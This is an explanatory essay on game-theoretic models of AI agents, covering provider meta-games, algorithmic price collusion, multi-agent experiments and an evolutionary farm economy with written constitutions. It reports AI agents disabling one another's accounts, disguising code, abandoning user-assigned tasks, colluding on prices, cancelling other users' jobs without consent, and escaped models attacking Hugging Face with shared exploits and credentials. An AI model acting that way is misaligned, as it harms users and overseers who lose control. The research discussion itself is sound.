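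|---|---|
| **Everyone cooperates** | −2.3 |
| **One role cooperates, the other defects** | −2.7 |
| **Everyone defects** | −4.0 |

The first figure is $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-5)$. Cooperation is best for the large provider because its clients mostly meet each other, so whatever one of them gains by defecting usually comes from another. The small provider's clients rarely meet each other. If they defect, they lose nothing in 90 percent of their games and 4 in the rest, an average of −0.4, compared with −2 if they cooperated. In the only equilibrium, the large provider's clients cooperate and the small provider's clients exploit them.

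With the dataset-swap payoffs, the large provider's clients would average 2.7 and the small provider's 4.6. The same outcome remains an equilibrium as long as the large provider's share is above 60 percent. Below that, the small provider's clients meet each other often enough that the small provider would gain by having its clients in one role cooperate.

Shaki and colleagues hold the shares fixed, but clients who could compare results would want to switch to the small provider. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models a market in which providers first commit to rules for their conversations and each user then picks the provider that serves them best. In the dataset swap, every client who switched would gain, but switching would leave fewer cooperators to exploit. If the large provider's share fell from 90 to 60 percent, its clients' average payoff would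 fall from 2.7 to 1.8, and that of the small provider's clients from 4.6 to 3.4. Selection among providers can therefore undo the cooperation that a large provider creates.

### When a large share helps

A large share is an advantage in some coordination games. Suppose three clients each choose 0 or 1, and those in the majority split a prize of 100. The providers again have shares of 90 and 10 percent, and each picks 0 or 1 at random for all its clients. If the providers pick the same number, every client gets a third of the prize. If they pick different numbers, a client of the large provider gets nothing only when both other clients use the small provider, which happens 1 percent of the time. Overall, clients of the large provider average 34.7 and clients of the small one average 21.3.

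The small provider wants to copy the large one's number, but the large one gains when the numbers differ, so both randomize. This result depends on the prize being fixed. If everyone gained from using the same standard, the large provider would have no reason to avoid a match.

Depending on the game, a medium share can also be best. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, ten clients each choose a number, and those who choose the same number win only if there are exactly four of them. A provider with four clients does better per client than one with five, because the fifth can't join the winning group.

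### Providers that serve only one role

If each developer serves only one role, the meta-game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Suppose one developer's model runs every buyer's agent and another's runs every seller's. Clients of the same developer never meet, so neither developer bears any of the harm its clients do to their opponents. In a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, both developers tell their clients to defect, as the clients would have done on their own.

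Cooperation therefore requires some provider to guide clients on more than one side of the same game, which concentration alone doesn't guarantee. If the two developers merged, the combined company would tell everyone to cooperate. This would benefit buyers and sellers who trade with each other. But two competing sellers also occupy different roles in the same game, and cooperation between them means high prices.

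### What providers can observe and enforce

Repetition can sustain cooperation among providers even when none is large enough to choose to cooperate in a single round. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem for this case. If providers are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to any achievable average payoffs that give each provider more than its minimum. They do this in an approximate equilibrium, where no provider can gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating.

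After each round, a provider sees every move in the games its clients played. With so many games, it can tell what share of all clients in each role took each action, but not which provider instructed them. Suppose three providers each guide 80 percent of the clients in a different role and 10 percent in each of the other two. If 1 percent of the clients in some role depart from the agreed plan, any of the three providers could be responsible.

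The proof solves this problem by putting one provider at a time under review. At random moments that the others can't predict, this provider switches all its clients in each role to a single action as a test. If it guides 10 percent of the clients in a role, it can't move more than 10 percent of them by itself. When another provider happens to deviate toward the same action during a test, the change is too large for one provider to have caused. This clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next one. If the provider under review is the one cheating, departures from the plan occur more often than its tests can explain, and the others punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

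Companies are unlikely to run such a scheme, and this result, like other folk theorems, allows too many outcomes to predict much. But it shows that providers can play a repeated game even in a market where their agents are anonymous, because a provider with a tenth of the market visibly affects the totals while one client among millions does not.

The model also assumes that clients obey and that providers care about their clients' combined payoff. Obedience is a reasonable assumption for many software agents. The assumption about providers is less safe, because developers mostly train models to give each user a useful answer, and their own profits may depend on something else. Shaki and colleagues present the model as a possible future and do not claim it describes current deployments.

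### The choice of an agent as a strategic move

Principals can also play a meta-game when they choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two firms use agents to bargain over a contract. Each firm chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Better models make the contract more valuable. The tool does too, but it also gives the second firm a larger share. The payoffs, after costs and with the first firm's listed first, are these:

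| | First firm: expensive | First firm: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second firm: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second firm: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second firm: expensive with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second firm: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first firm does better with the cheap model whatever the second does, and the second always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each firm therefore gets a payoff of 3.90, although both would do better with expensive models and no tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The first firm gains 0.72 and the second loses 0.05. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the example is not evidence of how often it occurs.

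A principal can also choose how hard its agent bargains. Hadfield and Koh point out that people have long gained an advantage by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal, and that AI agents make it easier to choose the negotiator's preferences. Suppose two principals have 10 to divide, and each can send either a flexible agent or a tough one that rejects anything below 7. Two flexible agents get 5 each. A tough agent gets 7 and leaves a flexible one with 3, but two tough agents reach no deal. In the equilibrium where both principals randomize, each sends a tough agent 40 percent of the time, so 16 percent of negotiations fail. Each principal averages 4.2, less than the 5 they would get if both always sent flexible agents.

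### Choosing and selling pricing algorithms

Sellers make a similar choice when they adopt pricing software. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) studies two sellers whose algorithms respond to each other's prices almost instantly. Each seller keeps its algorithm until a random opportunity to replace it arises. This temporary commitment can rule out permanently low prices, which are always an equilibrium in a standard repeated game.

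To see why, let cooperation in the dataset swap stand for a high price and defection for a low one. Seller A's algorithm always charges the low price. Seller B loses nothing by choosing tit-for-tat, since both sellers earn 1 until A changes its algorithm. When A can change it, A can earn 3 by starting high and then matching B. Continuing to charge the low price would earn A only 1, because B's algorithm responds before A can gain much from undercutting it. B therefore gains by choosing tit-for-tat while A is still charging the low price.

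With two possible prices and either of two standard models of demand, the monopoly price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than the competitive profit. These results assume that sellers look only at the algorithm their rival is using now. If sellers also consider earlier events, Lamba and Zhuk find many more equilibria, some with conflict.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company selling agents to competing firms might "backdoor collusion" by offering agents that keep prices high. The value of such an agent to one buyer depends on which agents the other buyers use, so the seller has reason to think about the whole market.

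An experiment by Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, shows that a software provider may need little control. It used data from 966 people in fixed pairs, who designed pricing rules on a dashboard modeled on commercial tools. The rules in each pair competed in five games of 50 periods each. Prices ranged from 2 to 10, there were no production costs, and the lower price won the sale. Two sellers who always charged 2 would each earn an average of 1 per period, compared with 5 if they always charged 10. The rules couldn't depend on the period number, so nobody could plan to undercut the other seller only at the end.

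Every participant could choose any rule, and the treatments changed only the advice and defaults. A short warning about price wars raised prices significantly. Prices were highest when the dashboard also recommended tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10 and offered a button to select it. Access to a neutral AI advisor had no significant effect. A real provider could profit from such a button if it takes a commission on sales, or if customers who earn more are more likely to keep their subscriptions. When language models replaced the human participants, reasoning models reached higher prices than people had, largely because they chose tit-for-tat more often.

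Competing firms could still make their agents different enough to prevent high prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one difference at a time between pricing agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1:

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Both told to value long-run profit** | 22% |
| **One told to value only immediate profit** | 10% |
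| **One with less data on its rival's past prices** | 7% |
| **One large and one smaller model** | 21% |

Differences in goals and information reduced prices much more than a difference in model size did. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also found that seemingly harmless changes in prompt wording substantially affected how far prices rose. The main risk of a common supplier may therefore come from the goals, data and default instructions it gives its customers' agents. Two firms that buy from different developers could still have high prices if they use the same pricing instructions.

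### An agent that matters although nobody uses it

An agent can change a market just by being available. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives an example in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as the maximum number of rounds, to make the outcome as fair as possible. At first Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00.

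Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to other rules, under which fairness is 0.990. Nobody uses the new model under these rules, but Alice gains from the change and now gets 0.52, while Bob gets only 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the poisoned apple effect.

To estimate how common the effect might be, the researchers used results from 80,100 simulated games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion among 13 language models. They treated some models as available, added another, and calculated how the equilibrium and the regulator's choice would change. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, the new model often helped one side and hurt the other. Up to about three in ten of these cases were poisoned apples, depending on the type of game and the regulator's goal.

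Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made poisoned apples more common overall, even though banning the new model would undo the effect in Alice and Bob's example. In bargaining with a fairness goal, poisoned apples rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent of the cases where one side gained and the other lost. A regulator with only one ban may already have used it on another model, and a new release can change both which model the regulator wants to ban and which rules it prefers. Poisoned apples became rarer only when the regulator could ban many models.

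Language models actually played the games, but the releases and the regulator were hypothetical. This regulator knows the payoffs under every set of rules and always switches to the best set, even if fairness improves by only 0.014. Actual regulators know much less and change rules slowly, so the effect would probably be rarer. A platform that automatically adjusts its own rules could be more vulnerable to it.

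### Copies with conflicting instructions

A provider is a single player only if its agents pursue a common objective, and sharing a model doesn't ensure this. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

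The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their code as another agent's. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the rest. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to a performance contest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

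The copies sabotaged one another's work, which a single player would not have done, so they were acting for their separate principals. Copies of newer models reached truces, but they first had to discover one another's instructions and negotiate, as agents from different developers would. Anthropic used copies of a single model in each run, so the experiment can't show whether copies reach a truce more easily than different models do.

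Copies can also behave alike without coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their payoffs. Nobody had chosen that strategy for its effect on the group, whereas the provider with 90 percent of the clients would have told them to cooperate.

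High prices are harder to interpret. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny on a public listings board. A single player controlling all the sellers would keep prices high, but separate players who feared retaliation, or copies that had learned the same pricing habits, might also do so.

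Tasks that require agents to make different choices can separate similarity from coordination. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that ran on one model and tended to choose the same option. The agents saw no extra number in one condition, all nine saw the same number in another, and each saw a different number in a third. The two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts across all groups and differed only in how the experimenters distributed those prompts among the groups.

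| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The table shows the average number of completions per group. Different numbers helped both models because they gave the agents a reason to choose differently. They did not help a third model, Haiku, whose agents always chose the same option. A provider acting as a single player could have assigned the agents to different options without the numbers.

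### One agent for each user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how far separate agents fall short of a single decision-maker. It compared giving each user an agent that could message the other agents with sending every user's request to one agent, the coordinator. The users had different goals but shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, or a clinic's calendar. The first two rows below show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often the agents both booked an urgent patient on time and rebooked the patient who lost that slot, when the relevant facts arrived over several calls.

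| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Merge queue** | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| **Clinic calendar** | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

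Little of this gap looks like deliberate defection, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the meal and trip groups, the agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the request had reached its working context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages recovered 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without this change recovered 46 percent.

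Models also differed in how they treated other users' work. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it. A single decision-maker would also cancel less important jobs to make room for better ones, but here agents canceled other users' work without permission.

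Shared instructions made the groups act more like one player. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Claude groups with four and eight users then did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent when every agent was told to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and finish booking before ending the call. The coordinator scored 84.3 percent without those instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

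A developer could build similar instructions into every copy of its model, and a platform could require them of agents from different developers. Either could then act much more like the single player in Shaki and colleagues' model. But a user whose job ranks last would do better if their own agent ignored the ranking while everyone else's agents followed it. Similarly, a client of the cooperating provider would gain by switching to the one that defects.

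## Selection among agents that choose their trading partners

A client that switches from a cooperating provider to a defecting one gains only while other agents keep trading with it. If those agents could see which instructions the client followed, they could refuse to trade with it. Models of such refusals fall between repeated games and pure selection, because their agents follow inherited rules without planning but act differently depending on whom they meet.

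### Preferences as visible commitments

Suppose a buyer's agent can punish a seller that has delivered junk, but doing so lowers the agent's own payoff and can't undo the damage. An agent that cares only about its own payoff won't punish, and sellers who know this send junk. If sellers can see that the agent values retaliation for its own sake, they deliver properly, and the agent rarely has to punish anyone. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, showed in a model that mutants with such an incentive can reproduce more successfully.

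Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the underlying method in 1992. Under this method, preferences determine behavior, behavior determines payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. In their example, the players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) gives an example that also applies to the dataset swap. In a population of self-interested agents, everyone defects and earns 1. A few agents then appear that value mutual cooperation at 6, although it earns them only 3 in copies or customers. When one of them meets a self-interested agent, both defect. When two of them meet, each prefers to cooperate if the other does, because it values mutual cooperation at 6 and defecting at 5. If they cooperate, they average $1 + 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$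 is their share of the population, while everyone else averages 1, so they spread from any starting share. If they defect against each other instead, they earn 1, like everyone else.

Newcomers have an advantage only if agents can see each other's preferences. If they can't, a newcomer cooperates only if it expects at least half of its partners to cooperate. While newcomers are rare, they defect like everyone else and have no advantage. If they became a majority and cooperated, self-interested agents would exploit them and grow faster.

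*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) generalizes both halves of this example to two-player games between randomly matched agents. If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone used it. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In the dataset swap, the first result points to mutual cooperation and the second to mutual defection.

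Visible commitments can also reward aggression. In another example from Alger and Weibull, two agents want the same resource. If both insist, each loses 1, and if both yield, each gets 2. If only one insists, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Self-interested agents facing each other insist two thirds of the time and average 0.67. But they yield to an agent that visibly always insists, which then gets 4. If every agent must either always insist, always yield or be self-interested, the stable population has 10 agents that always insist for every 3 that are self-interested. Everyone then averages 0.15 instead of 0.67, so visible preferences have made the whole population worse off.

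### Meeting one's own type

Hidden preferences can still support cooperation if agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, $\sigma$. When a type is rare, $\sigma$ is the probability that one of its members meets another. It is 0 under random matching in a large population and 1/2 between siblings. It would also be 1/2 for agents that did half their trading on a platform reserved for their own lineage and the rest in a large random market.

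Alger and Weibull found that selection then favors agents that put weight $1-\sigma$ on their own payoff and weight $\sigma$ on what they would earn if their partner used the same strategy. These agents already behave as would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by behaving differently. The result requires some technical conditions, but it does not require agents to recognize one another.

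In the dataset swap, the favored agents never cooperate if $\sigma$ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In between, they cooperate with probability

$$\frac{4\sigma - 1}{1+\sigma},$$

which is two thirds when $\sigma = 1/2$. The lower limit may look too low, since newcomers that always cooperate among defectors earn $3\sigma$ and need $\sigma$ above 1/3 to beat the defectors' payoff of 1. But newcomers that cooperate only occasionally need less. When two of them meet and just one cooperates, they earn 5 between them, compared with 2 if both defect.

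*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) models agents that choose their own partners instead of being matched by a fixed process. A matching is stable in this model if both members of every pair are willing to do what they agreed, and no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

The type that Wang and Wu call parochial efficient does well under these rules. It cares about the pair's joint payoff, but only when its partner is of the same type. In the dataset swap, such agents pair up, cooperate and earn 3 each. No pair can earn more than 6 in total, so no competing type can average more than 3. The parochial type does at least as well as any rival at any population share. This also holds when types are hidden and agents see only public labels, provided they correctly understand what the labels reveal.

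Parochialism protects these agents from exploitation. Suppose defecting against a cooperator paid 7 instead of 5. An agent that cared about the joint payoff with any partner would then accept nothing so that a selfish partner could get 7, because mutual cooperation gives a joint payoff of only 6. Parochial agents would make this sacrifice only for each other, so the gain would stay with their own type.

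### An economy of farms

In Wang and Wu's model, an agent loses nothing by rejecting a partner and finding a better one, whereas in *Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang, rejection leads to a large loss. In Chassang's model, selection must also preserve gifts to humans that bring the agents nothing in return, which is harder than preserving cooperation among agents.

Half of the agents run barley farms and half run hops farms. At the start of each round, every agent chooses between two kinds of seed. Each barley farm is then randomly matched with a hops farm, and each agent sees its partner's type and accepts or refuses to trade. They can make beer that round only if both accept. Finally, each agent decides what share $s$ of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close, and new ones replace them. Each new farm inherits the rules of an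 existing farm, chosen with probability proportional to that farm's investment.

In the mathematical version, every harvest is worth 1, and a number $\alpha$ describes how much an agent cares about humans. The agent chooses $s$ to maximize

$$\ln(1-s) + \alpha \ln s.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(1-s) = s$, so

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

An agent with $\alpha = 0$ keeps everything, and one with $\alpha = 1$ gives away half. The agent never considers how its gift will affect its number of successors.

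### Altruists and chains of enforcement

A plain altruist and a selfish agent both trade with everyone, but the altruist gives away half its beer, while the selfish agent keeps all of its beer and grows twice as fast. If new farms replaced all the old ones every generation, selfish agents that started with 1 percent of the farms would hold a majority after seven generations.

Altruists can respond by refusing to trade with agents that don't share. In a population of these enforcers, a selfish newcomer makes no beer and disappears. But a plain altruist, which trades with everyone, does just as well as an enforcer, because enforcers accept it and there are no selfish agents to refuse. Plain altruists can therefore accumulate through copying errors. Selfish agents can trade with them, so once plain altruists exceed half the population, a selfish newcomer makes more than half as much beer as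 an enforcer, keeps all of it, and grows faster.

Enforcers could also refuse to trade with agents that trade with non-sharers, which would exclude plain altruists. But no rule would punish agents for dropping this second requirement. Chassang proves that the same problem affects any finite chain of such rules, because an agent can always drop the last one without penalty.

A recursive enforcer shares, and it refuses any partner whose rules are weaker than its own in any respect, including this refusal rule. Among recursive enforcers, a rare newcomer that has dropped any of the rules can trade only with other newcomers, so it makes almost no beer and dies out. The population is therefore deterministically evolutionarily stable, meaning that a very large population returns to its original state after a single small invasion.

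A larger invasion can succeed. Suppose recursive enforcers that give away half have a share $p$ of the farms, and selfish agents have the rest. Each type can trade only with its own kind. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability $p$ and invests half its beer, while a selfish agent finds one with probability $1-p$ and invests all of it. Enforcers grow faster only if

$$\frac{p}{2} > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{2}{3}.$$

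For any share $s$, the threshold is $1/(2-s)$. If new farms replace all the old ones each generation, a small difference in the starting point soon becomes decisive:

| Enforcers at the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 73% | 79% | 87% | 96% |
| **60%** | 53% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

This problem doesn't arise for Wang and Wu's parochial agents. They can always find each other, so even a small minority loses no trade by being selective.

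### When mutations keep coming

Real rules change repeatedly, so stochastic evolutionary stability describes where a finite population with recurring mutations spends its time in the long run, as those mutations become very rare. Selfish agents need only a third of the farms to gain the advantage over recursive enforcers, whereas enforcers need two thirds to gain it back, so chance more often moves the population toward selfishness.

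The difference is already large with ten farms, one of which changes hands at a time. A single selfish newcomer among nine enforcers eventually takes over with probability $1.5^{-9}$, or 2.6 percent, while a single enforcer among nine selfish agents does so with probability $3^{-9}$, or about 1 in 20,000. If mutations are very rare and equally common in both directions, the population consists entirely of enforcers only 0.2 percent of the time, and that share falls toward zero as the number of farms grows. Chassang considers equal mutation rates optimistic, because a written principle can lose its force in many more ways than it can regain it.

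The result predicts where the population ends up but gives little information about how long that takes. With 100 farms, the chance that a single selfish newcomer takes over is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, so if mutations were rare, enforcers could last far longer than needed. Frequent mutations are a more immediate danger. Suppose a fixed fraction of each new generation loses the rules and becomes selfish, and no agent regains them. With half the beer going to humans, even a very large population of recursive enforcers collapses if this fraction exceeds about 10 percent.

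### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Recursive enforcers lose ground when they are a minority because they keep giving beer away and refusing most partners. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers do these things only when they are numerous enough to do so without losing ground. In one numerical version, they begin refusing other types once they have half the farms, begin sharing beer at 85 percent, and reach the full share of one half at 95 percent.

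| Share of pragmatic enforcers | Refuse selfish agents? | Share given to humans | Own investment | Selfish agents' investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | No | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **60%** | Yes | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **90%** | Yes | 25% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| **97%** | Yes | 50% | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Chassang proves that pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish agents if refusals start at a share of at least one half and gifts start no earlier than refusals and no earlier than $1/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the full share given to humans. Under these conditions, as mutations become very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. With the thresholds in the table and ten farms, this happens about 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for recursive enforcers.

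The drawback of this resilience is that humans get nothing until pragmatic enforcers have 85 percent of the farms. Enforcers with less than half the farms behave exactly like selfish agents, so selection doesn't help them and only chance can bring them to a majority. Selection doesn't preserve their unused rules during that time either, so if copying tends to erase such rules, a population that has fallen below half may never recover.

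### What language models did on the farms

Chassang also ran the economy with language-model agents. Each of 100 farms had a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that served as its only memory. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision with the constitution in its prompt, and at the trading stage it also had information about the partner's principles. Runs lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in each.

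In every round, the model had a 25 percent chance of rewriting one randomly chosen principle in each farm's constitution, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution, with instructions to preserve existing information and add useful observations, such as which seeds grew well. These additions could displace principles about humans, because a constitution could hold at most ten principles of 50 words each.

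All farms in a run began with the same constitution. Altruists had to return at least 50 percent of their beer to humans. Simple enforcers also had to refuse partners that didn't commit to at least 40 percent, and recursive enforcers had to refuse partners without a similarly selective trading rule. The table gives averages over ten runs for each constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
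|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| **Simple enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Recursive enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| **Pragmatic enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Recursive enforcers gave humans a larger share than simple enforcers did but hardly any more beer, because their refusals to trade reduced production. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades but still sent humans about a quarter more beer, though the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). They also sent humans the most beer when Chassang repeated the ten runs with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and in single runs with GPT-5 mini.

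No constitution stopped the decline in the share going to humans, which had fallen to about 6 percent under the first three constitutions by the last 20 rounds. The share for pragmatic enforcers stayed above that for both other kinds of enforcer throughout, but it kept falling too. Agents continued to refuse trades after the sharing those refusals were supposed to protect had mostly ended, so late in the runs, farms were still losing production to rules that no longer helped humans much.

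It is unclear how much selection contributed to this decline. Random rewriting alone gave each of the ten places in a constitution about a 2.5 percent chance of replacement per round. At that rate, an original sharing principle would survive 100 rounds in about 8 percent of lineages, though the model might write a new sharing principle. Unlike the arithmetic market, this experiment had no neutral condition to separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection.

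The pragmatic constitution also differed from the one in the theorem. It required agents to return 50 percent if their partner committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise, so gifts were never supposed to fall to zero. Because agents could not observe the number of pragmatic enforcers, it relaxed the trading rules when the average share returned to humans in the previous round fell below 40 percent. It was also the longest of the four constitutions and mentioned sharing most often, so random rewriting may have taken longer to erase the idea of sharing. The experiment is encouraging evidence for flexible enforcement, but it can't show that waiting for a majority caused the improvement.

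### Reading a partner's principles

All these forms of enforcement assume that an agent can tell what principles its partner follows. Chassang treats this as a design choice because developers can publish their agents' principles, which isn't possible for the preferences that animals evolve. Anthropic, for example, publishes a detailed constitution for Claude. But Lawfare points out that AI companies draft such documents in private and enforce them without third-party oversight. Even if a partner can read an agent's prompt, as the programs in an earlier section read one another's code, it can't be sure that the model will follow the prompt.

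The farming model can show how reliable the check must be. Suppose a selfish agent displays the recursive enforcers' constitution but keeps all its beer, and each partner detects this with probability $q$. Among enforcers that give away a share $s$ and always recognize each other, the mimic invests $1-q$ on average and an enforcer invests $1-s$. Mimics therefore die out only if

$$q > s.$$

A more generous rule needs better enforcement. If enforcers give away half, they must catch more than half of the mimics. They also lose trade when they wrongly refuse each other. If each enforcer does this in 10 percent of their meetings, both accept in only 81 percent, and the required detection rate rises to about 60 percent.

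A mimic can also cheat only slightly. If it gives away 45 percent instead of 50, it gains an advantage unless partners detect it about 9 percent of the time. That rate is much lower than for larger cheating, but the difference is also much harder to see. Ely and Szentes found the same difficulty with slightly self-promoting machines. Chassang suggests that agents could respond to a partner's observed choices instead of its stated principles. For gifts to humans, a public record of each farm's deliveries might be enough, without anyone having to interpret a constitution.

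Refusing to trade also works only if agents need one another. If a single firm could grow both crops and brew its own beer, other agents would have nothing to withhold from it. Chassang notes that having only a few providers of language models does not necessarily cause this problem, as long as many separate agents still have to trade.

### Deterring bad conduct or selecting it out

Community enforcement in a repeated game works by deterrence. A planning agent behaves well because it expects others to punish it otherwise, so an effective threat rarely has to be carried out. Refusing to trade with a cheat is a similar punishment, but the farming agents don't respond to threats. As Chassang puts it, future punishments don't deter bad principles, so selection has to remove them.

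Deterring selfish agents can avoid the production losses that come with removing them. If 40 of 100 farms close each round, a selfish newcomer lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and an enforcer that meets it in that time also loses a round's production. These losses continue because new mutants keep appearing. Planning agents that recognized the rule and expected others to enforce it could switch to sharing immediately, and trade would continue.

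Selection also works on agents that can't understand a threat or don't care about their own future. But it has to act on whatever carries the bad principle. Human groups that punish selfish members may outcompete other groups because their members cooperate more. A group of farms that enforces gifts to humans gets no such benefit, because the gifts slow its growth.

Ideas can also spread between agents without any agent being copied. Chassang discusses the incident in which escaped OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. According to reports, the agents used an improvised message board to share exploits and credentials. One agent passed on a mistaken belief about how its task was scored, and a later agent accepted this belief and organized hundreds of others. Some agents on the board refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

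Techniques and goals spread among the agents, but the reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Refusing to trade with an agent reduces its resources, but it doesn't stop other agents from reading what it has written. Chassang compares this to bacteria, which can pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria as well as to their own descendants. A bad principle can therefore persist in the population after every agent that started with it is gone.

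## Which model fits a deployment, and what follows for developers and agents

Many deployments will probably mix the two kinds of model, as Chassang's farms did. An analyst can still find out which kind explains most of the agents' behavior by measuring how well each of the five assumptions holds.

| Question | What to measure | Suggests a repeated game | Suggests selection in an anonymous market |
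|---|---|---|---|
| **How many agents are there?** | How often the same agents meet before one of them leaves | Many times | Rarely |
| **Do identities persist?** | The cost of a new account, compared with the gain from cheating once | Higher than the gain | Lower than the gain |
| **What do agents remember?** | Whether an agent acts differently when testers change its partner's record | It does | It doesn't |
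| **What can agents see?** | How much one agent's action changes what others see, compared with ordinary fluctuations | A lot | Hardly at all |
| **Do agents adapt before their developer replaces them?** | Rounds needed to adjust to a rival, compared with rounds until the next version | Fewer | More |

Developers need an experiment to find out whether an agent uses its memory, because an agent can store records that it never uses. In Erlei and Meub's markets, the GPT-5.1 consumers could recognize experts that had cheated them but rarely punished those experts.

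The answers can also support different models. If a firm replaces its agent every few days but gives each new version the old one's records, the firm is the lasting player. An anonymous market involves selection only if somebody copies successful agents or drops unsuccessful ones. Otherwise the agents respond to prices and their mix stays the same.

### A freight market with 3 carriers and with 3,000

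Suppose three carriers serve one freight route, and each has an agent that posts a price every morning. Shippers book 300 truckloads a day with the cheapest carrier and pay at most 1,000 per load. Each load costs a carrier 800, and any carrier can hire enough trucks to take them all. If all three charge 1,000, they split the loads and earn 20,000 each per day. An agent that charges 990 earns 57,000 that day. If prices then fall to 800 for good, it earns nothing afterward, so undercutting doesn't pay as long as

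$$\frac{20{,}000}{1-\delta} \ge 57{,}000, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge 0.65.$$

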